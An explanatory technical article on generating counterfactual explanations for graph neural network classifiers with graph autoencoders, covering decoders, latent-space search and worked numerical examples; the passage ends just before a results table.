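# Counterfactual explanations for graph classifiers generated by graph autoencoders

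## What is a counterfactual explanation of a graph classifier, and why generate one with an autoencoder?

A graph classifier assigns one label to a whole graph. A counterfactual explanation of it is an altered version of the input graph that the classifier labels differently, with as little changed as possible. Comparing the two graphs shows what would have had to be different for the label to change. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, traces the idea to Wachter and colleagues, who in 2017 proposed explaining automated decisions this way, for instance by telling a refused loan applicant what salary would have been enough. Methods for graphs came a few years later. Some of them produce the altered graph with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a graph into a short list of numbers and rebuilds a graph from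 them.

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. A computer stores the graph as two matrices. The feature matrix X has one row of numbers per node (for an atom, a code for its element). In the adjacency matrix A, the entry A_ij is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. This shows only whether a bond exists, so distinguishing single from double bonds requires extra entries for each edge.

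Most graph classifiers are graph neural networks. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, give their common form. Each node i starts with its own features as its vector, h_i⁽⁰⁾ = x_i, and in layer l it updates that vector from those of its neighbours N_i:

h_i⁽ˡ⁾ = UP( h_i⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, AGG({ h_j⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ : j ∈ N_i }) )

AGG pools the messages from a node's neighbours, for example by taking their sum or mean, and UP merges the result with the node's own vector. This process is called message passing. After three layers, an atom's vector depends on everything up to three bonds away. A readout step, often the sum of all node vectors, then gives one vector for the whole graph, and a final layer turns it into a probability for each label.

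Suppose such a network f labels a molecule mutagenic (liable to cause genetic mutations). A chemist may want to know what in the structure led to that label. If removing one nitro group (a nitrogen with two oxygens) is the smallest change that switches the label to "non-mutagenic", the molecule without the group is the counterfactual graph, and the missing group is the explanation.

### The definition and its distance

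De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, state the standard definition, which in slightly different letters reads:

G* = argmin over G′ of dist(G, G′), subject to f(G′) ≠ f(G)

G is the factual graph, whose label needs explaining. G′ is a candidate graph, and the edits a method allows determine which graphs are candidates. The classifier f is already trained and stays fixed. If there are only two labels, G′ must receive the other one, but if there are more, a user normally names a target label y* and requires f(G′) = y*. Several candidates can be equally close to G, so *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of closest graphs for each label other than the original. Some authors also restrict the candidates to realistic graphs. In *Graph Counterfactual Explainable AI via Latent Space Traversal*,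 Hansen, Pegios and colleagues (2025) look for the nearest alternative that is "in-distribution", meaning that it could plausibly have come from the same source as the real data.

The definition does not specify dist, and methods use different distances. In the survey by Prado-Romero and colleagues, one method counts the edges present in one graph and absent from the other, while another, made for molecules, uses the Tanimoto index, a standard measure of how much two structures have in common. De Sanctis and colleagues add up changes to edges and changes to node features. The choice of distance can change which counterfactual is closest. If only edges are counted, swapping a carbon for a nitrogen gives a distance of zero, and cutting one bond of a ring gives the same distance as cutting off a hydrogen, although chemists would not consider these changes equally small. The difficulty predates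 machine learning. The philosopher David Lewis held that "if S were so, Q would be so" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S does, and Freiesleben notes that Lewis regarded the vague notion of closeness as the weak spot of the theory.

Closeness matters because it keeps irrelevant changes out. If the altered molecule has lost the nitro group and also a methyl group that has no effect on f's output, a reader will attribute the new classification to both losses. Freiesleben makes the same point with a loan applicant whose alternative profile differs in salary and, needlessly, in gender. An alternative that is close but not closest gives a sufficient condition for the other decision, but may include unnecessary changes.

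In practice, few methods solve the constrained problem directly. Most minimise a loss of the form L = L_pred + β·L_dist, where the first term pushes f away from its original label, the second penalises distance, and β sets the balance. This loss is convenient for gradient descent, but it only encourages a label change instead of requiring one. Prado-Romero and colleagues point out that one widely used version admits graphs that are not counterfactuals as solutions, including the unchanged input. A method that uses such a loss has to check separately that the label changed.

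### Subgraph explanations and adversarial examples

The older and still more common way to explain a graph neural network is to mark the part of the graph that mattered to its prediction. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) formally defines a factual explanation as a subgraph on which the classifier keeps its label, and a counterfactual as a nearby graph on which the label changes. Subgraph methods usually require the user to set the subgraph's size in advance, as *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) notes, whereas a search for the smallest change that flips the label finds the size itself.

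A subgraph explanation also cannot include links that are absent from the graph. Villia and colleagues illustrate this with a network of drug interactions. A classifier predicts that drugs A and B are safe together, and a subgraph explanation identifies the existing links behind that prediction. A counterfactual might add a link between A and a third drug, C, and change the prediction to a warning, which is more useful for a patient already taking C.

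Adversarial examples are hard to distinguish from counterfactuals. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model err, such as a picture of a turtle altered so that an image classifier labels it a rifle. Both are solutions to the same optimisation problem, which is to find an input close to the original that the model gives a different output. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that the two are formally equivalent. Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning*, distinguish them by aim, since an attacker usually wants a change nobody notices, while an explainer wants to change few features. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods of both kinds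 are equivalent and derive upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

Freiesleben rejects the equivalence of counterfactuals and adversarial examples by imagining an image classifier that is always right. For a handwritten 3, the nearest image that this classifier labels 9 is a real 9 that looks rather like the 3. That image is a counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples because it never makes a mistake. An adversarial example must therefore be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be.

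That distinction seems right, but it is hard to apply to molecules. The altered molecule may really be harmless, in which case f has classified it correctly, or it may still be mutagenic, in which case the edit has exploited a quirk of f. Finding out which would take a laboratory test, possibly on a compound nobody has ever made. An adversarial flip still shows a real sensitivity of f, but it does not support the conclusion a chemist would like to draw, that f has picked up on something about mutagenicity.

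### Why search is hard on graphs

Edits to a molecular graph are discrete, since a bond either exists or does not and an atom is, for example, carbon or nitrogen. A method therefore can't adjust the graph slightly and observe how the classifier's output changes, as it can with the pixels of a photograph. It has to try combinations of edits one at a time, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The molecules in BBBP, a dataset about which compounds cross the blood–brain barrier, have on average about 24 atoms and 25 bonds. Twenty-four nodes form 276 pairs, so there are 2²⁷⁶ possible edge sets, a number with 84 digits. Even with a limit of two deletions and two additions, there are about ten million candidates, not counting changes to atom or bond types.

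Villia and colleagues ran this limited search as a baseline. It found a counterfactual for every graph in their four synthetic datasets, but for only 65% of the BBBP molecules and 54% and 44% of the graphs in two datasets of sentences, taking 43 to 59 seconds per graph on average. Some of the failures were timeouts, so some of the remaining graphs may have had small counterfactuals that the search didn't reach.

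Most of those ten million candidates are also not molecules. A carbon atom forms four bonds, so an edit that gives it a fifth produces a graph that doesn't represent a molecule. Other kinds of graph have their own rules. For citation networks, *ATEX-CF* (2026), an explainer that borrows from adversarial attacks, rules out an old article citing a newer one.

Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, measured how often existing explainers produce chemically valid molecules. They ran several methods on a dataset of mutagenic and non-mutagenic compounds and recorded the share of outputs that the chemistry program RDKit could read as a legal molecule. The share was 0.2% for C2Explainer, which can add edges as well as delete them; 5.0% for XPlore, the method of De Sanctis and colleagues; and 50.8% for CF², which only deletes edges. The test somewhat disadvantages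 C2Explainer and XPlore because their output does not specify bond types, so Bechtoldt and Bender had to treat every added edge as a single bond. They were also presenting a competing method. Still, a single bond is the choice least likely to violate valence limits, and a different convention would probably not raise 0.2% to a usable level.

### Explainers that only delete edges

The first explainers kept the search manageable by allowing only edge deletions. The best-known example is CF-GNNExplainer, by Lucic and colleagues. It multiplies the adjacency matrix A entry by entry with a mask P of zeros and ones, giving the altered graph Â = P ⊙ A. To produce P, a sigmoid function maps the entries of a real-valued matrix to values between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.5 determines which edges stay. The method starts with all edges in place, then repeatedly computes the loss and uses its gradient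 to update the real-valued matrix. It keeps the graph that changes the classifier's prediction with the fewest deletions. Lucic and colleagues tested it on node classification in three artificial datasets with planted patterns. It found counterfactuals for most nodes, removed fewer than three edges on average, and matched the planted patterns with at least 94% accuracy.

The mask has a built-in limit, which De Sanctis and colleagues show in one line of calculus. The gradient for an entry of the mask is

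∂L/∂P_ij = (∂L/∂Â_ij) · A_ij

and where the original graph has no edge, A_ij is 0 and the gradient vanishes. However strongly the classifier would respond to a new bond, the method never learns of it. For some graphs that leaves no solution at all. If a classifier decides by whether a graph contains a ring, no deletion will turn a graph without rings into one that has them. Nor can a binary mask turn a double bond into a single one or exchange one element for another.

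How many graphs a method can flip without adding edges depends heavily on the data. In tests by Villia and colleagues, CF² flipped 22% of the BBBP molecules and 1% and 6% of the sentence graphs. In tests by Bechtoldt and Bender, which used other classifiers and datasets, it flipped 62% of the mutagenicity compounds and 76% of a set of proteins. Later methods that also add edges flip more graphs, but they produce the broken molecules described above.

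### The autoencoder and the hope placed in it

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns a graph G into a latent code z, a vector (or one vector per node) much smaller than the matrices X and A. The decoder turns z back into a graph, the reconstruction. Training adjusts both networks together until the reconstruction matches the input. Because the code is too small to store every detail of the graph, the networks have to rely on regularities in the training graphs, such as carbon having four bonds and certain rings being common.

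A plain autoencoder gives no guarantee about codes that lie between those of the training graphs. The variational autoencoder deals with this by encoding each graph as a probability distribution q(z|G), usually a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate. During training it draws z at random from that distribution before decoding, so a whole neighbourhood of codes has to decode to roughly the same graph. Training maximises the evidence lower bound:

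log p(G) ≥ E_q(z|G)[ log p(G|z) ] − KL( q(z|G) ‖ p(z) )

The left side is the log-probability the model gives to the graph G, which takes too much computation to calculate directly. The first term on the right, the reconstruction term, measures how probable the decoder makes the original graph, averaged over codes drawn for that graph. In the second term, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and p(z) is the prior, usually a standard normal distribution. With these choices, the second term equals ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), summed over the coordinates, and is zero only when μ is 0 and σ is 1 in every coordinate. This term pulls the codes of all graphs towards the same central region, which leaves fewer gaps between them.

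The two terms work against each other. If the divergence has too little weight, the codes drift apart and the gaps return, but if it has too much, every graph gets nearly the same distribution and the code no longer identifies the graph. *GCFX* (2026) reports that the traditional variational graph autoencoder has trouble learning meaningful codes and generates graphs with little diversity. It proposes rounding each code to the nearest vector in a learned, discrete set.

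An autoencoder is useful for generating counterfactuals because its latent code is continuous, while the graph is discrete. Hansen and colleagues encode the factual graph, move its code across the classifier's decision boundary, and decode the result. Working with the code lets the search use gradients, and one move can change atoms and bonds together. *CLEAR* (2022) instead trains the autoencoder to output the counterfactual directly, giving both encoder and decoder the target label. Such a model can handle unseen graphs without a new search for each one. Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo (2025) note that generative explainers can also offer several counterfactuals for one graph by sampling the latent space repeatedly.

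This approach assumes that small moves in the latent space produce small, realistic changes to the graph. The training objective encourages this but does not ensure it. The decoder must output each edge as either present or absent, so a code can move some distance without changing the graph and then change several bonds at once. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, note that latent spaces are usually much simplified, with most of the data's complexity in the decoder, so a short straight step between two codes may not be a short step between two graphs. Bechtoldt and Bender go further and call a continuous latent space "a questionable model" for objects as constrained and discrete as graphs.

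Testing the hypothesis takes four measures. Validity is the share of generated graphs that the classifier assigns the target label. Proximity is how close the counterfactual graph is to the factual one. Plausibility is how well the counterfactual graph fits the distribution and domain rules of real graphs. Faithfulness is how accurately the difference between the two graphs reflects what the classifier relies on. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. For example, chemists call a molecule valid when it obeys valence, which is part of plausibility as defined here. The use of "fidelity" is even less consistent. Villia and colleagues use it for the drop in the classifier's confidence in its original label, while Bechtoldt and Bender use it for, among other things, whether a second, separately trained classifier also changes its prediction.

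## How does a graph autoencoder turn a graph into numbers and back?

The encoder of a graph autoencoder is usually a graph neural network, which computes a vector for each node by message passing. The designer can keep these vectors as the latent code or pool them into a single vector for the whole graph. Kipf and Welling (2016) kept the node vectors in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, with 16 numbers per node. Simonovsky and Komodakis (2018) pooled them in *GraphVAE*, representing each molecule of up to nine non-hydrogen atoms with a vector of 20 to 80 numbers.

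When each node has its own code, the seventh vector produces the seventh node of the output. A reader can then compare the factual and counterfactual graphs atom by atom, and a search can change one atom's code without changing the others. But listing the same molecule's atoms in a different order gives a different sequence of vectors, so the distance between two molecules' codes depends partly on an arbitrary numbering. Winter, Noé and Clevert (2021), in *Permutation-Invariant Variational Autoencoder for Graph-Level Representation Learning*, point out that a path from one such code to another changes the node order as well as the structure.

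A single code for the whole graph can avoid this. The model of Winter and colleagues gives a graph the same code in any node order. They replaced edges one at a time in 1,000 random graphs of 20 nodes and found that the code moved further from the original with more replacements. This is encouraging for counterfactuals, but a search needs small changes in the code to produce small changes in the graph, which this result doesn't show. A single vector also has to hold every detail of the graph, and *GCFX* attributes decoders' trouble with individual node features and edges to such codes.

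### The inner-product decoder

Kipf and Welling's decoder has no weights to train. It computes the probability of an edge between nodes i and j from the dot product of their codes:

p(A_ij = 1 | Z) = σ(z_i · z_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Take three nodes with the codes z₁ = (2, 0), z₂ = (1.5, 0.5) and z₃ = (−1, 1).

| Pair | Dot product | Edge probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 1–3 | −2 | 0.12 |
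| 2–3 | −1 | 0.27 |

Keeping the edges with a probability above 0.5 leaves only 1–2, and node 3 has no edges.

The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when the dot product is positive, meaning the two codes point less than 90 degrees apart. Rotating all three codes together does not change the probabilities, and doubling their lengths makes the probabilities more extreme, but the decoder still predicts the same edge. Moving a single code usually changes the probability of every edge at that node, so distance in this latent space is only a loose guide to the number of edits.

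*Sign Rank Limitations for Inner Product Graph Decoders* (Lee, Zhang and Kondor, 2024) uses the angle rule to work out which graphs this decoder cannot produce. For example, the nitrogen of a nitro group is bonded to a carbon and two oxygens, which have no bonds among themselves. With two numbers per node, the codes of these three neighbours must all lie within 90 degrees of the nitrogen's code. They therefore span less than 180 degrees, so at least two of them are less than 90 degrees apart and the decoder wrongly bonds them. In general, a hub and its mutually unconnected neighbours, n nodes in all, need at least (n + 1)/2 numbers per node. With sixteen numbers per node, the bound allows a carbon's four neighbours but rules out a hub with more than 30 unconnected neighbours, which is not unusual in a social network.

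Using more numbers per node does not help the autoencoder tell symmetric atoms apart. The two oxygens of a nitro group are the same element and have the same neighbour, so message passing gives them identical codes if the feature matrix records only elements. The dot product of a non-zero vector with itself is positive, so the decoder wrongly joins the two oxygens. A variational encoder adds noise that can separate their codes, but the noise contains no information about bonds.

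Kipf and Welling built the inner-product decoder for a different task, predicting missing links in a large citation network. On three such networks, their variational model ranked a true link above a non-link about 91% to 94% of the time. When Winter and colleagues used the non-variational version to reconstruct whole graphs of 12 to 20 nodes, the figure was 57% to 59%, where guessing gives 50%. Winter and colleagues' own model reached 97% to 98%. The inner-product decoder also outputs only edges, so it cannot change elements or bond types, just as an edge mask cannot. *Exploring Variational Graph Autoencoders for Distribution Grid Data Generation* (2025) notes that this decoder is still the default in PyTorch Geometric, a popular software library.

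### Decoding the whole graph at once

GraphVAE's decoder is an ordinary feed-forward network that takes the single code z and outputs, in one step, three tables of probabilities for a graph of at most k nodes. The first is a k × k table whose diagonal gives the probability that each node exists and whose other entries give the probability of each edge. The second gives the probability of each chemical element for each node, and the third gives the probability of each bond type for each pair of nodes. A counterfactual from this decoder can therefore differ from the factual graph in its elements, bond types and number of atoms.

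However, the decoder's first slot need not correspond to the first atom of the input. A graph with n nodes has up to n! orderings, about 6 × 10²³ for 24 atoms, and each can give a different adjacency matrix for the same graph. Suppose the factual graph in the three-node example has the single edge 1–2. The usual reconstruction loss adds up −ln of the probability that the decoder assigns to each correct entry, which gives a loss of 0.49. Swapping the names of nodes 1 and 3 puts the edge between 2 and 3. The graph is the same, but the loss rises to 4.49, and training on it would push the decoder away from a good reconstruction.

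The list of edits is wrong in the same way. An entry-by-entry comparison of the two versions shows one deleted edge and one added edge, although the graph has not changed. This is a serious error in a counterfactual explanation, which consists of these edits.

Simonovsky and Komodakis solve the problem by graph matching. For each training graph, their method scores how well every pair of input nodes fits every pair of output nodes, then runs 75 rounds of an approximate matching algorithm. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, converts the approximate matching into a strict one-to-one assignment, which the method then uses to compute the loss. The method treats the assignment as fixed for that training step, so gradients do not pass through it. Comparing pairs with pairs takes time proportional to k⁴.

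They also trained a version without matching, which always used one standard order of atoms. The share of random codes that decoded to a chemically legal molecule rose from 56% to 81%. But only 24% of those molecules were distinct, compared with 76% with matching, and the average log-likelihood of the reconstruction fell from −0.48 to −2.39. For counterfactuals, the worse reconstruction probably outweighs the gain in legal molecules, since every reconstruction error looks like an edit.

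Winter and colleagues replace the matching algorithm with a third network, trained alongside the encoder and decoder. It gives each input node a score, and sorting the nodes by score matches them to the decoder's order. On small organic molecules, the model predicted bond types (including "no bond") with 99.25% accuracy, averaged over the types. The largest of these molecules have 29 atoms and 406 pairs of atoms, so even an error rate below 1% could leave one or two wrong bonds.

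### Keeping the nodes in order

The autoencoder of Hansen and colleagues needs no alignment step. Its encoder F and decoder D are built so that, for every reordering π of the nodes,

D(F(π·G)) = π·D(F(G))

This property is called permutation equivariance. Node i of the output always corresponds to node i of the input, so the graphs can be compared entry by entry, both to compute the loss and to list the edits. The latent code has one number per node, a design that comes from *Interpreting Equivariant Representations* (Hansen, Calissano and Feragen, 2024).

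The equivariance comes from the linear layers. An unrestricted linear map from one n × n table to another has n⁴ weights, or 6.25 million for 50 nodes. In an equivariant map, the weight from input entry (i, j) to output entry (k, l) depends only on which of the four indices are equal, for example i = k and j = l. Four indices can be equal or different in 15 ways, and Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks* that 15 basis elements therefore span all such maps, whatever the size of the graph. One element copies each off-diagonal entry to the same position in the output, another transposes the table, and others sum rows, columns or the whole table. The layer learns only a weight for each element, with a separate set of 15 weights for each pair of input and output channels.

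The decoder then produces the graph in four steps:

p(G|z) = p(B|z) · p(V|z, B) · p(A|z, B, V) · p(E|z, B, V, A)

B records which nodes exist, V holds their attributes, A records the edges, and E holds the edges' attributes. Because each decoding step depends on the earlier ones, the decoder can rule out edges to absent nodes and, in molecules, bond types for absent bonds.

An equivariant code still depends on node order, so the distance between two codes can overstate how much their graphs differ. The codes (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.2, 1.0) may come from the same graph with its nodes listed in different orders, but they are 1.84 apart. *Interpreting Equivariant Representations* proves that when codes have one number per node, sorting each code before measuring gives the smallest distance over all orderings, which is zero here. A search that starts from the factual graph's code and changes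 it gradually keeps the same node order, so it mostly avoids the problem.

Symmetric molecules are harder to reconstruct. In a bare ring of six carbons, all the atoms are interchangeable, so an equivariant encoder has to give them the same distribution. Given six equal numbers, an equivariant decoder has to assign every pair of carbons the same edge probability, so it cannot return the ring. GraphVAE avoids this restriction because its output slots differ from one another. Most molecules are less symmetric than a bare ring, but many have interchangeable parts.

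Symmetry may contribute to the large reconstruction errors that Hansen and colleagues report: 48 on a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, 167 on mutagenicity data and 193 on anticancer data. If these figures are negative log-likelihoods, sampling from the decoder would almost never return the exact input. The decoder's most likely graph could still be close to it.

### From probabilities to a graph

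All these decoders output probabilities, which a rule then has to turn into a graph. The simplest rule keeps each edge whose probability is above 0.5. If the edges are independent, this also gives the most likely graph, which in the three-node example has a probability of 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.61. Sampling each edge instead gives a different graph 39% of the time, most often the chain 1–2–3. For elements and bond types, the equivalent rule picks the option with the highest probability.

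Domain knowledge can change which edges the decoded graph includes. Because a molecule is connected, Simonovsky and Komodakis join all the probable nodes by their maximum spanning tree, the set of connecting edges with the highest total weight, even if some of these edges have probabilities below 0.5. In the example, this would add edge 2–3 despite its probability of 0.27. The same code can therefore give different counterfactual graphs under different decoding rules.

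Training an autoencoder to reconstruct graphs does not require a definite graph, because the loss uses the probabilities directly. A counterfactual search, however, has to pass the decoded graph to the classifier and find out how its output responds to the code. By the chain rule, with p for the edge probabilities,

∂L/∂z = ∂L/∂A · ∂A/∂p · ∂p/∂z

With a threshold, A jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 0.5 and is constant everywhere else. Its derivative, the middle factor, is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the gradient gives the search no direction. Feeding the probabilities directly to the classifier would restore the gradient, but the classifier was trained on graphs in which each bond is either present or absent. Its output for a bond value of 0.27 may not resemble its output for either case.

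The Gumbel-Softmax method, introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), is a compromise between the two. *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) sets out the steps. For each option j with probability π_j, draw u_j uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the noise g_j = −ln(−ln u_j). Picking the option with the largest ln π_j + g_j would give an exact random sample, but that choice is again a jump. The method replaces it with a smooth function:

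x = softmax( (ln π + g) / τ )

For edge 2–3, the options are "edge" (0.27) and "no edge" (0.73). Suppose the noise is 1.8 for "edge" and 0.3 for "no edge". At a temperature τ of 1, the edge gets the value 0.62, and at τ = 0.1 it gets 0.993, almost a whole bond. A low temperature thus gives nearly discrete graphs, but it also flattens the function for most draws, which weakens the gradient again. In this draw, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the slope with respect to ln π for "edge" from 0.24 to 0.07.

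Hansen and colleagues use τ = 1, so the classifier receives many fractional bonds during their search. As alternatives, they mention averaging the loss over several sampled graphs or taking the most likely graph. If the search uses soft graphs, the final graph has to go through the classifier again after rounding, because rounding may change its label.

### Size, independent edges and collapsed codes

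Tables with an entry for every pair of nodes grow with the square of the graph's size. GraphVAE's three tables have 441 entries for molecules of up to nine atoms and 7,562 for molecules of up to 38. Hansen and colleagues also pad every graph with empty nodes to a fixed size, so that the model can process many graphs together. They capped molecules at 50 atoms in two datasets and 30 in the third, and their models cannot handle anything larger. A 24-atom molecule in a 50-node table uses 576 of the 2,500 entries. A counterfactual can turn one of the empty nodes into a new atom.

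GraphVAE assumes that nodes and edges are independent of one another given the code. Suppose a carbon already has three bonds, and the code leaves open which of two atoms gets the fourth, with a probability of 0.5 each. Because the decoder draws the two bonds independently, it includes both a quarter of the time, giving the carbon five bonds when it can form only four. In *Graph Deconvolutional Generation*, Flam-Shepherd, Wu and Aspuru-Guzik (2020) attribute GraphVAE's difficulty in matching its training data to this assumption, and they build message passing into the decoder instead. Hansen and colleagues' decoder works in four steps, but this order does not by itself make one bond depend on another.

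Larger graphs have more chances for such conflicts. In Simonovsky and Komodakis's tests with 40-number codes, 54% of random codes gave a legal molecule when the limit was nine atoms. With other, drug-like molecules, the share was 34% for a limit of 20 atoms and 13.5% for 38. A counterfactual search starts from the code of a real molecule, so it may produce legal molecules more often than random codes do.

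Weighting the divergence term too heavily can also make the codes of all graphs nearly alike, a failure known as posterior collapse. Changing a code would then hardly change the decoded graph. Hansen and colleagues guard against this by starting with a low weight on the divergence term and raising it gradually. Their final divergences, between 31 and 41 on test graphs, show that the codes carry information.

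The usual prior also conflicts with the inner-product decoder. It pulls all codes towards zero, where every dot product is zero and every edge has a probability of 0.5. But the decoder needs long code vectors to make confident predictions. Kipf and Welling suggest that a Gaussian prior may be a poor choice for this decoder.

Dropping the divergence term does not guarantee accurate reconstruction either. When Simonovsky and Komodakis trained GraphVAE without it, the log-likelihood improved only to about −0.37, where 0 would be perfect. The model reproduced its training graphs perfectly only when there were at most a few hundred, few enough to memorise. Encoding and decoding may therefore alter a factual graph even before a search changes its code.

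## How is the latent code moved until the decision flips?

The idea of searching an autoencoder's latent space for counterfactuals comes from research on credit decisions. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, wanted to tell people whom a model had turned down what they could do about it. The smallest change that satisfies the model may be one that few people in the applicant's position could make, such as a large rise in income. They therefore trained a variational autoencoder on clients' records and searched only among records that its decoder could produce. Their algorithm, REVISE, encodes a client's record x and then takes gradient steps on the code z to reduce

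ℓ( f(D(z)), y* ) + λ · c( x, D(z) )

where D is the decoder. This is the usual sum of a prediction loss ℓ and a distance c with the weight λ, here applied to the decoded record. REVISE stops as soon as the label changes.

A decoder makes unusual records unlikely, but it doesn't enforce rules. For one client predicted to default, REVISE generated a counterfactual with a most recent bill of about 2,060 but a highest bill over the past six months of about 1,549. Joshi and colleagues point out that these values contradict each other, since the highest bill can't be lower than the most recent one. A graph decoder can break valence limits in the same way.

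*Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) uses a plain autoencoder, drops the distance term, and moves the code until the decoded input reaches a chosen probability of the target label, normally 0.5. On images of handwritten fours and nines, Latent-CF changed 30% of the pixels, while gradient descent on the pixels themselves changed 97%. A pixel-based method with five loss terms changed only 15.5%, but it took 7.3 seconds per image, compared with 1.4 seconds for Latent-CF. Replacing the plain autoencoder with a variational one made little difference.

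A step in latent space can change many decoded features at once, including some that don't need to change for the decision to flip. In a loan example from Latent-CF, one applicant had a 94.6% probability of default. Latent-CF brought it just below 50% by cutting the loan from $22,000 to $12,600 and raising the credit score from 589 to 656, with income almost unchanged. It also raised the interest rate from 9.2% to 11.3%, which wouldn't normally lower the risk of default. In a graph, such side effects would appear as irrelevant edits.

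### The classifier-guided search

Hansen and colleagues brought this kind of search to graph classifiers, using their permutation-equivariant autoencoder. They train the encoder F, the decoder D and the classifier f in advance and then keep all three fixed. For a factual graph G, the search runs as follows:

1. Encode the graph: z₀ = F(G).
2. Decode the current code zᵢ into a soft graph with Gumbel-Softmax.
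3. Classify the decoded graph, and stop if it has the target label.
4. Otherwise move the code one step, zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ − ε∇L(zᵢ), and return to step 2.
5. After N steps, stop in any case and return the last graph.

The loss is

L(z) = −log p( y* | D(z) ) + λ‖z‖

where p(y* | D(z)) is the probability that the classifier gives the target label for the decoded graph. This cross-entropy term is large when the probability is small, so descending its gradient moves the code towards graphs that the classifier labels y*. The search needs the classifier's gradient but no other access to its workings, and the same autoencoder can serve for any classifier of the same kind of graph.

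Hansen and colleagues set λ to 1 and allow 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.05. Their optimiser, Adam, rescales the gradient so that each coordinate moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. A coordinate could therefore move about 50 units in 1,000 steps, while the prior puts most values between −2 and 2. This means the search can reach any part of the latent space where the decoder was trained, and can also go well outside it.

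The penalty λ‖z‖ measures the code's distance from the origin, the centre of the prior, rather than from where the search began. Its gradient, λz/‖z‖, has the same length everywhere, so it pulls the code inwards with constant force even where the classifier's gradient gives no direction. If the factual graph's code lies far from the origin, the penalty pulls the search away from it. Only the starting point and the early stop keep the counterfactual graph close to the factual one. REVISE, by contrast, penalises distance from the original input.

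Penalising the code's distance from the origin might still help plausibility by keeping the code from moving too far out, but it is a rough safeguard at best because the decoder is trained on few codes near the origin. A code drawn from a standard normal prior in 50 dimensions typically has a length of about 7, and hardly any are shorter than 5.

The search can also fail. Hansen and colleagues state that it is certain to end because it is limited to N steps, but that it may not find a counterfactual. When it doesn't, it returns a graph that still has the original label, which the user has to discard.

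### A three-node example

The three-node graph from the previous section shows how the label changes as a code moves. Nodes 1 and 2 have the codes (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5), and the inner-product decoder turns dot products into edge probabilities. Suppose the classifier detects triangles. The factual graph has only the edge 1–2, so its label is "no triangle". If node 3's code moves from (−1, 1) to (a, 1) and everything else stays fixed, the dot products of node 3's code with those of nodes 1 and 2 become 2a and 1.5a + 0.5.

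| a | Probability of edge 1–3 | Probability of edge 2–3 | Graph after thresholding at 0.5 | Product of all three edge probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | edge 1–2 only | 0.03 |
| −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | chain 1–2–3 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.69 | triangle | 0.39 |
| 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.76 | triangle | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | triangle | 0.74 |

The thresholded graph gains edge 2–3 when a passes −1/3 and becomes a triangle when a passes 0. A classifier that accepts fractional edges could instead multiply the three edge values and output "triangle" when the product exceeds 0.5, which first happens near a = 0.42.

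The soft version has a useful gradient. With the loss −ln(product), no penalty and ε = 0.1, gradient descent takes a from −1 to −0.71, −0.46, −0.23, −0.04 and 0.12 in five steps. The thresholded graph is then already a triangle, but the search continues for three more steps, until the product reaches 0.53 at a = 0.48. The extra steps are harmless here, but in a larger graph they could push other edges across their thresholds and add edits that aren't needed for the flip.

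The opposite error is worse, because a search that checks only the soft graph can report a counterfactual identical to the factual graph. For example, a classifier might detect graphs with at least two edges by checking whether the edge values sum to more than 1.5. At a = −0.7, the three probabilities sum to 1.52, so the soft graph gets the new label, although the thresholded graph is still the factual graph, with just one edge.

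Random decoding can also stop the search too early. If each step drew whole edges at random, the draw would be a triangle 3% of the time at the first position and 28% of the time at a = −0.04. Over the first five draws, the chance of at least one triangle is 54%, so more than half of all runs would stop before a reached 0, with a code whose most likely graph is not a triangle. The batch version of Hansen and colleagues' algorithm partly protects against this, since it decodes a stopped code again at every later step and resumes the search if the label has changed back.

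In the example, the length of the full six-number code falls from 2.92 at the start (a = −1) to 2.77 at the counterfactual (a = 0.42), so the penalty also falls. A penalty on distance from the starting code would have risen from 0 to 1.42.

### What the search achieved on molecules

Hansen and colleagues tested the method on three molecule datasets. AIDS records whether a compound is active against HIV, Mutagenicity whether it is mutagenic, and NCI1 whether it is active against cancer. The classifiers ranked a random positive above a random negative 99% of the time on AIDS, 82% on Mutagenicity and 79% on NCI1, so the classifiers being explained on the last two datasets were mediocre.

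All three comparison methods use the same autoencoder. Random decoding draws a code from the prior and ignores the factual graph. The nearest-graph method returns the training graph of the other class whose code is closest. Neighbour averaging decodes the average of the ten closest codes of the other class. The table gives the flip ratio, also called validity, and the average graph edit distance from the factual graph.

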